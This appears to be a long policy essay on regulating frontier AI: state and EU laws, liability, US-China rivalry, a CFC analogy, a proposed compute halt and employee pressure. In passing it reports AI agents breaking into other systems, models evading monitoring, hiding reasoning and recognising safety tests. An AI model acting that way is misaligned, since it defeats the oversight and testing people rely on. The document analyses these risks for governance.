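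Officials could still learn of a design change that makes a model harder to monitor. California and New York require large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. About every three months, developers must also send officials a confidential summary of any assessment of such internal risks. New York's new AI office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could probably ask about changes such as recurrent depth without a new law.

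The law might not require a report if an agent broke into another company's systems, as OpenAI's did in July, but hurt nobody, did limited damage and did not deceive its developer. The definition of a critical incident covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

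Illinois adds an outside audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. These rules answer part of Karpf's objection about who pays evaluators, but the developer still hires the auditor and could choose a lenient one. The audit checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily.

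### Europe's code and the White House Accord

The European code of practice comes closer than any other measure to influencing how developers train their models. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume a company that follows the code is complying with the AI Act, which is binding. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the code's main requirement is that a company that finds a model's risk unacceptable must reduce it before going further. Transparent chains of thought are one of the measures it can use. A company that relies on readable reasoning to keep a risk acceptable would therefore need a substitute before giving up that reasoning.

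Companies that sign the code also have to report a loss of monitorability. One example in the code is a chain of thought that has become less legible to people. As Constantin notes, the reports go to the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the European Commission. But the company does not have to reverse the change it reports, and the public may never see the report. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models, so Astra came out just after the AI Office gained its powers.

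The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, has no legal force. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies are due to hire auditors before they know the standards those auditors will apply. The accord could affect training methods if the standards set a minimum level of monitorability, but internal controls can mean little more than written procedures and a named person in charge.

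### What a federal law might do

Amodei used to favour laws that required only disclosure, because nobody knew what form the risks would take. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he argued that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test powerful models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

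Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to Parekh, companies would have to assess a model when they start training it or using it internally, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. Parekh considers this close to a licence to train.

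A rule that delays a model's release when it fails a safety test can deter a company from using risky methods without a fine. Suppose a new model earns $1 billion a month, and failing the test delays it by three months. If the risky method always fails and the safer one always passes, the risky method adds $2 billion in profit but costs $3 billion in delay. If it fails only half the time, the expected cost of delay is $1.5 billion and the company will take the chance. The choice depends on how much more often the risky method fails than the safer one. If the safer method fails 10% of the time, the risky one has to fail more than about 77% of the time before the safer one pays better.

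Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to stop models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety measures. A threshold gives an advantage to companies whose methods make safety easier to demonstrate, while a cap applies equally to all methods and could even encourage recurrent depth, which gets more performance out of a smaller model.

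OpenAI also wants a federal law. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on capabilities, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports. He wrote that governments should set shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work. This requirement could make readable reasoning commercially valuable again, depending on who designs the test.

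Parekh contrasts Amodei's plan with OpenAI's November essay, which describes no role for government. The two companies are closer than this contrast suggests, given Lehane's September statement, although that statement does not explicitly propose letting an agency block a training run. Neither company's proposal has been enacted. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, and Parekh expects Senate Democrats to introduce comprehensive AI legislation. President Trump would still have to sign it.

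### The dispute over state law

Congress can override state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. By its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

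Londono (2026) responds to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that federal law should override state AI rules, known as preemption, because a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety but is open to preemption on issues such as deepfakes and content labels.

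The existing state laws only weakly support Londono's argument because they are so similar. A company can satisfy every state by sending one report within 72 hours. The argument would be stronger if states started to regulate training. A developer cannot easily train the same model in two incompatible ways, so it would have to build separate models, follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or leave a market. A single national rule would make more sense in that case, but only if it addressed training. A federal law that required disclosure and barred states from doing more would protect companies that choose riskier methods.

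OpenAI prefers that states adopt matching rules that Congress later makes national, an approach Lehane calls "reverse federalism". This avoids much of the problem of differing state laws, but rules that many states can agree on may require little. The three existing laws all let the company choose its training method.

### Paying for harm

Liability does not require legislators to know which training method is safe. If developers have to pay for the damage they cause, they have a reason to find out for themselves, and they know more about their systems than any regulator does. In negligence cases, American courts ask whether a company took reasonable care. A famous test from Judge Learned Hand in 1947 treats a company as careless if

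B < P × H,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is how much it lowers the probability of an accident, and H is the harm the accident would do. Suppose giving up the risky method costs a company $2 billion in profit and lowers the chance of a $300 billion accident by one percentage point. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $3 billion, so a company that keeps the method is negligent. If it expects to pay for the whole accident, it will also save money by switching.

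Liability can work against lock-in too. In a 1932 case, Hand's court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. Frontier developers therefore cannot count on the defence that their rivals all train models the same way. In many states, people who claim that a product's design was defective are also expected to show that a reasonable alternative existed. A working version of a safer method such as Scientist AI could supply that evidence, even if few companies had adopted it. However, courts have not settled how far product liability applies to AI models.

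Amodei wants to keep existing liability and says that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from paying for harm. California's and New York's AI laws take the same approach and leave duties under other laws in place. People cannot sue a developer for violating New York's RAISE Act, but they can still sue under ordinary law. They would have to prove what caused their injury, which may be hard when a user, another company's software and a model all played a part.

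Liability stops working for the largest harms because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If the developer in the example has assets of $50 billion, an extra one-percentage-point chance of the accident costs it at most $500 million on average, far less than the $2 billion it gains. A disaster that killed most people would leave nobody to sue. Even for smaller harms, damages may arrive years after the accident, too late to influence a company that expects the race to end soon. Mowshowitz calls liability vital but insufficient, and Amodei wants regulation as well as liability.

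In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial answer. When a modest accident shows that a company risked a disaster it could never pay for, a court would add punitive damages for that risk. Suppose a method has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, and a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident with the same cause. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion a year, and the smaller accident happens about once every ten years, so courts would have to add $10 billion each time it happened. If the accident did $50 million of damage, the punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. The proposal also fails if the disaster happens before any smaller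 accident does.

Governments could require AI developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine how developers train their models. But governments can also limit liability, as the United States did for nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and companies did not want to build without more protection. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for an accident at $560 million and made the government responsible for most of that amount. A government that badly wants AI might likewise limit developers' liability, which would weaken their incentive to make it safe.

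### Large companies, new methods and the limits of legislation

Rules often favour large companies because many compliance costs are fixed. A cost of $20 million a year is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04% for one that earns $50 billion. The state laws reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from their most expensive duties, and few newcomers can afford frontier training anyway. A more serious concern is that the largest developers have the most influence over standards. Under SB 53, companies must describe how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which those developers do the most to shape. A newcomer with a different method might have to prove it safe with tests that suit its rivals' models. Lehane replies that the leading companies already write their own rules, so public standards would reduce their power.

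Rules can also lock in existing technology. American nuclear regulators built their licensing rules around light water reactors, which made other designs harder to approve, and in 2019 Congress ordered them to write rules that could fit any type. A law that required every AI model to reason in readable text could similarly block a better way of monitoring it. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* is meant to avoid this by requiring companies, in many cases, to use safety measures that at least match the state of the art at the time. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the code is also meant to be interpreted by its purpose because AI changes so quickly. In California, a state department must review each year whether the law's definitions still fit. If developers learn to build frontier models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the current definitions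 will miss them.

A law can set a required result and let companies find the method. Legislators would struggle to write a law that named a safe training method, since experts disagree about which one is safer and open-ended reinforcement learning is hard to tell apart from RLHF. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut certain emissions by 90% within about five years, without specifying a method. Manufacturers could not sell a model without a certificate, and selling an uncertified car carried a fine of up to $10,000, more than most cars cost. Carmakers protested and won delays, but by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. Honda met the 1975 standards with a different engine design and no converter.

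An equivalent rule for AI could set a minimum share of planted misbehaviour that monitors must catch. With 1,000 test cases and a true detection rate of 95%, the measured rate would usually fall within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth, which is precise enough to enforce. Companies could meet the standard with readable reasoning, tools that read a model's internal activity, or something new. But engineers can measure exhaust gases directly, while planted misbehaviour is a stand-in that may be easier to catch than misbehaviour a model would try to hide. A model might also recognise the test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, and for years they passed in America while polluting far more on the road. Regulators would therefore need access to models in everyday use inside the company, and the power to withdraw approval when results there differ from the test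 results.

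## Rival countries and worldwide agreements

A national law cannot stop a developer in another country. If the United States made its companies wait for safety research to catch up, Chinese companies could keep going, and the United States might lose its lead without making anyone safer. Amodei writes that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first. He has argued that authoritarian governments would carry on if democracies stopped, because AI is worth so much to them and nobody could enforce a promise to stop.

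Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, list four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough superiority to dominate the world), a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. Bauschard (2026) challenges the second assumption in *The Race to What?* He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and minerals matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees little reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

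### How quickly a rival would catch up

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months. This fits Amodei's view that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asserts that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down without an agreement.

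The answer depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American models. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed US official who considers this the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

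Suppose an American leader has kept a steady lead of eight months over a Chinese follower. Some of the follower's progress comes from its own research, which continues at a constant rate. The rest comes from copying, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If a is the share of progress that came from the follower's own research before the slowdown, and the leader stops completely, the follower catches up after

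8 × ln(1/a)/(1 − a) months.

| Share from the follower's own research | Leader stops | Leader halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | Caught after 8 months | Caught after 16 months |
| Three-quarters | Caught after 9 months | Caught after 22 months |
| Half | Caught after 11 months | Never quite caught, but the lead halves every 11 months |
| A quarter | Caught after 15 months | Never caught, and the lead settles at just under 3 months |

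A leader that stops gains only a few extra months from the follower's dependence on its work, unless the follower does almost no research of its own. A leader that slows down gains much more, because it also slows the follower. This favours slowing down over a unilateral halt. But nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much of their progress comes from their own research, and that share could rise if they responded by investing more in it.

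### Export controls and negotiation

Chinese developers also want American-designed chips, but the United States restricts their export. Amodei wants the US government to keep those restrictions while pursuing safety coordination with China. If the restrictions lengthen the American lead, they also lengthen the time available for caution. In the example, the leader would have 16 months instead of eight before a follower caught up.

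Export controls do not work perfectly. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, told a Senate hearing in December that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Controls also weaken as training becomes more efficient. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said DeepSeek's cheap model continued an existing fall in costs, and that people had misread it as a sudden break. The same trend lets a Chinese company train a better model each year with the chips it already has.

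Lifland thinks that even a well-protected American lead is far too short for the long slowdown he wants, which probably requires an international agreement. He favours an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. If the United States started with an eight-month lead, it would still be about five months ahead after three months of talks.

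A bigger lead can also be dangerous in itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country might start a preventive war if it expected a rival to gain permanent dominance. An agreement could reduce that fear, whereas export controls might increase it.

Some developers and researchers want governments to negotiate. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that international coordination "needs to become a top priority for governments". A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai has discussed a proposal for frontier laboratories in several countries to pause together, provided the pause can be verified. Such a conditional offer suits the matching case in the two-developer example, where each side does best by copying the other.

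Export controls can get in the way of such an offer. China has little reason to accept an agreement that makes its disadvantage permanent, and the controls encourage it to build a chip industry that outsiders would find harder to track. But the United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for inspections.

### What governments agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the results, which include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet did not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but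 the Chinese list still uses "AI". Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

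Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that could stifle it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's official account mentioned no specific safety mechanism. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

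If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government, and a quick warning through the incident channel could prevent retaliation. But neither the channel nor the dialogue limits how fast companies develop AI or which methods they use.

Other efforts include more countries but have less force. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General,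 asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

### How the world gave up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, shows that countries can agree to abandon a profitable technology. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as refrigerants that were neither flammable nor very poisonous. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and air conditioners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off chlorine atoms. Each atom can then destroy ozone repeatedly:

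Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in 1975 to stop if reputable evidence showed that the chemicals endangered health, but it did not consider the evidence good enough. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes, which looked likely to cost several times as much as CFCs and had no market without new regulation.

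In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was more than 30% lower than in earlier decades. In September 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits, though it did not concede that CFCs had already caused harm. It said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

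DuPont's motives are still disputed. New American rules looked likely, and an international agreement would bind its foreign competitors too. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont also saw a chance to profit from substitutes. It risked little, since CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries that used little got an extra ten years. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later restrictions covered products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

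These trade measures made joining more attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying outside and using cheap CFCs, but would lose 5 if it could no longer sell certain products to any of its trading partners. Once members account for more than 60% of that trade, the country does better by joining.

In March 1988 an international panel reported that the ozone layer was also thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. DuPont announced later that month that it would stop making CFCs altogether. In 1990 governments agreed on a complete phase-out and created a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Industrial countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by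 about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

Electronics companies replaced CFCs with other cleaning methods, while refrigerator makers adopted new chemicals, some of which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Governments set the first limits before many substitutes were ready, and those limits gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

### How AI compares

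| Condition | CFCs in the late 1980s | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A small number of chemical companies | A few frontier developers and even fewer makers of advanced chips |
| Visible harm | Measured ozone loss, with a known link to skin cancer | Some attacks by AI agents, but the worst dangers are still forecasts |
| Substitute | Several, usually more expensive but good enough for most uses | No safer system that does all the same work |
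| Verification | Production and trade records, backed by measurements of the air | Inspectors can count chips but need access to learn what they compute |
| Cost to producers | About 2% of DuPont's revenue | Almost the entire business of OpenAI and Anthropic |

AI compares well with CFCs only on the number of producers. The lack of a substitute for AI matters less than it seems, because the Montreal Protocol itself encouraged companies to develop some of the substitutes for CFCs. But DuPont could expect to keep selling refrigerants, whereas an AI developer might have to give up the agents that its customers value most. Governments also never expected CFCs to bring military dominance, so they had less to fear from a rival that cheated.

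Cheating on the ban on CFCs left evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A secret AI training run leaves no chemical trace, but a large data centre uses a lot of electricity and gives off heat, which might reveal it.

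Limits on chip sales could take the place of the protocol's trade measures. If the main producers sold advanced chips only to countries that accepted inspections, other countries would have a strong reason to join. This would work only as long as countries outside the agreement could not make good enough chips of their own.

### The case for a worldwide halt

Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want countries to stop progress towards superintelligence for as long as it takes to make it safe, possibly decades. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, or how much training would produce a dangerous one. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains models, which is much harder. More chips also spread around the world while countries wait. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction far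 beyond what people accept from any other industry.

Under the draft agreement, people could keep using existing AI, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require strong protection against misuse and several years of success in solving alignment problems.

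A halt gives safety researchers more time, but some people hope to save time by having AI do the research. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that time matters even if AI does most of this work. Scher and colleagues are more sceptical of using AI this way, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, in which at least one of these stays below a dangerous level. Governments would cap the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combined all three would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, while developers of safer tools would get legal protection. His proposal could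 therefore lead companies to develop a different kind of AI, whereas a simple halt would only delay the kind they are developing now.

Neither proposal has enough political support. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred examine how advocates might win that support for a lasting ban. They start from an argument by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small accidents could make a final disaster more likely, because the public would see no reason for a ban. The philosophers suggest that it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban.

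Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is acceptable to allow serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable fault, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive system might give no warning. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather build a campaign on anger about jobs lost to rapid automation, but they acknowledge that mass unemployment could also do harm, by helping authoritarian movements and increasing the risk of war. Campaigners would also lose credibility if the public found out that they had deliberately hastened the job losses. The ozone campaign did not need such tactics, because scientists could publicise harm that was already happening.

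### How countries could check

The plan from Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of the level at which California's law starts to apply, and about a quarter of what DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Developers could not legally train another model on the scale of R1, let alone a new frontier model.

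Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. They could combine sales records, compulsory reports, data on electricity use, tips from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips would be easier to track because only a few factories can make them. Anyone whose chips had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep those chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, but tamper-resistant features built into the chips might later do some of the checking.

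A calculation shows why the plan sets the limit so low. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips could perform 10²⁴ in about a week. Inspectors could therefore miss a few small clusters without much immediate danger, but they could not safely miss a warehouse full of chips.

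The plan also restricts research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. In approved training runs, inspectors would allow only listed methods. Governments could use such a list to rule out open-ended reinforcement learning or recurrent depth, neither of which the existing laws prohibit.

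Inspection would not stop a country that broke the agreement openly. The coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the country's AI project by other means. Such disruption could be extremely dangerous if the country had nuclear weapons.

### Whether a halt could last

Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He expects AI to bring benefits such as cures for major diseases, and he does not want to lose them. Under the draft agreement, people could keep using today's models but would have to wait for any benefits that only more powerful ones could provide. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends largely on how likely a disaster would be without the halt and how much the extra time would reduce the danger.

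Events in 2026 support Amodei's doubts about feasibility. The US government rejects global rules, and its agreement with China does not limit either country's AI development. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes a fatalistic belief in the industry that someone will eventually build anything that is possible. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not yet exist, but think leaders would find it if they understood the danger. The ozone case gives their view some support, since governments went from a convention without limits to binding cuts in two and a half years. They also propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, and the new dialogue could serve as a first step.

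Progress that needs little computing power would be a problem even for governments willing to halt AI development. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall threefold each year. If that continued, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would need two years to match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations if it started when the halt began, but only 27 days if it started three years later. Progress can also come suddenly. The Transformer alone cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, and a method unlike today's neural networks might need far less computing power.

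This is why the plan restricts research as well as chips, and why it would be so intrusive. A government that monitors researchers and controls data centres could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power much more, perhaps in the hands of fewer than ten people. They call for narrow powers and international oversight, but an authoritarian government might keep the powers and ignore the safeguards.

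The longer a halt lasts, the more it depends on controlling research. If training efficiency tripled each year, the computing power needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nine in two years and about 59,000 in ten. Governments might manage a two-year halt mainly by monitoring chips and large data centres. A halt lasting decades would fail unless they also stopped most of the research that makes training more efficient.

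## Pressure from employees, campaigners, customers and voters

Laws and treaties need political support, which people can provide, and people can also put pressure on AI companies directly. Researchers can refuse to work for a company, customers can buy from a rival, and voters can reward politicians who regulate. Some of these groups can see more of a company's methods than others, and what each can see limits what it can usefully demand.

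### Whom to persuade first

*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a 2022 forum essay, argues that if someone solved the alignment problem tomorrow, but the solution added 10% to the computing power needed for training, some companies probably wouldn't use it. In its view, even a small added expense could deter people who don't take the danger seriously, so someone has to change their minds as well as do the technical research.

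The author was most hopeful about persuading a few leading researchers and executives. A small minority of researchers produce most of the progress, a few companies pay for it, and the views of both tend to spread through the field. Campaigners could attract other researchers with good pay and interesting problems. They could also look for safety research that companies would want anyway because it improved their products. RLHF and readable reasoning both fit that description, at least for a time.

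The author treated appeals to the public and governments as "Plan B", fearing badly aimed laws full of loopholes, safety committees that approved everything, and public anger that turned on the campaigners. Successful appeals would also make AI companies less willing to listen. Still, general public concern could make every other approach easier, even if it achieved nothing directly.

The essay also argues that new information works best at persuading people who know little about a subject. Specialists have usually heard the argument already, so a new way of looking at it is more likely to persuade them.

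One commenter objected that persuading the whole industry would only delay the danger, because computing power would keep getting cheaper and published methods would accumulate until someone outside the industry built a dangerous system. The author replied that a persuaded industry would at least use the extra time to work on alignment.

Events since then support only part of the essay's strategy. By 2026 the heads of several leading companies had said publicly that AI could be catastrophic, but they kept competing. To hold back, a leader who fears disaster must also believe that rivals will do the same, as in the stag hunt.

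### Two public statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Employees of the companies that develop these systems later signed a more modest request, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

| | Open letter of March 2023 | Employee statement of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | More than 30,000 people, most of them outside the leading developers | 1,171 employees of frontier companies |
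| Addressed to | All AI laboratories, and governments if the laboratories refused | The US government |
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down |
| Cost to a company that agreed | Six months without a more powerful model | Almost nothing at first |

No leading developer announced a pause in response to the first letter, and no government imposed one. Musk signed it the same month he incorporated his own AI company. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail, but he also said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense at the time.

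The signers of the 2026 statement included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no good tools for slowing down together. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026). The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party to support it.

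John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge". A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed why common knowledge can matter more than how worried people are.

Suppose one of ten researchers will call for a slowdown without any support, the next will do so once one colleague has, the next once two have, and so on up to nine. Once the first speaks, the others follow in turn until all ten have spoken. But if the second researcher needs two colleagues to go first instead of one, nobody follows the first, although the group is almost exactly as worried as before. Organisers can avoid this by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together.

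Signing is easy, however, so it reveals little about what a company will do. Suppose you think a rival is 50% likely to be willing to hold back. If 90% of willing companies would let their leaders sign, and 60% of unwilling ones would too, the signatures should raise your estimate only to 60%. A delay in training is stronger evidence because the company gives up more. If 50% of willing companies would delay for six weeks, but only 10% of unwilling ones would, the delay should raise your estimate to 83%. In the two-developer race, 83% is just enough to make safety worthwhile when each company's loss from a disaster is 120.

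### What followed the July statement

Nolan reported that the statement came out on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 7 August. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Altman and Musk soon agreed that development should slow.

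The evidence that one resignation changed the industry's position is weak. Amodei did not give the resignation as a reason for his change of mind, and he had already signed the July statement six weeks earlier. An essay of nearly 4,000 words that commits a company to admitting outside evaluators also probably took more than four days to prepare. The resignation may well have affected when the leaders spoke and how many people listened.

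The evidence of influence is clearer for the July statement, which Amodei linked to and named his essay after. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits the term "pacing" to Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, and says that 394 OpenAI employees signed the statement. But the attack could have caused both the statement and the slowdowns, and OpenAI might have slowed down in August even without the statement. Most plausibly, the statement gave companies a shared goal that they could endorse without admitting that a rival had been right.

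The US government has not set up the international effort the signers requested, though its new dialogue with China could become part of one. The government had already shown it could delay particular models. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

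### Researchers who can leave

Employees have the most power when many of them threaten to leave at once and have somewhere to go. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he came back. He returned within five days. The staff were defending him and the value of their shares, so the episode doesn't show that they would use this power for safety.

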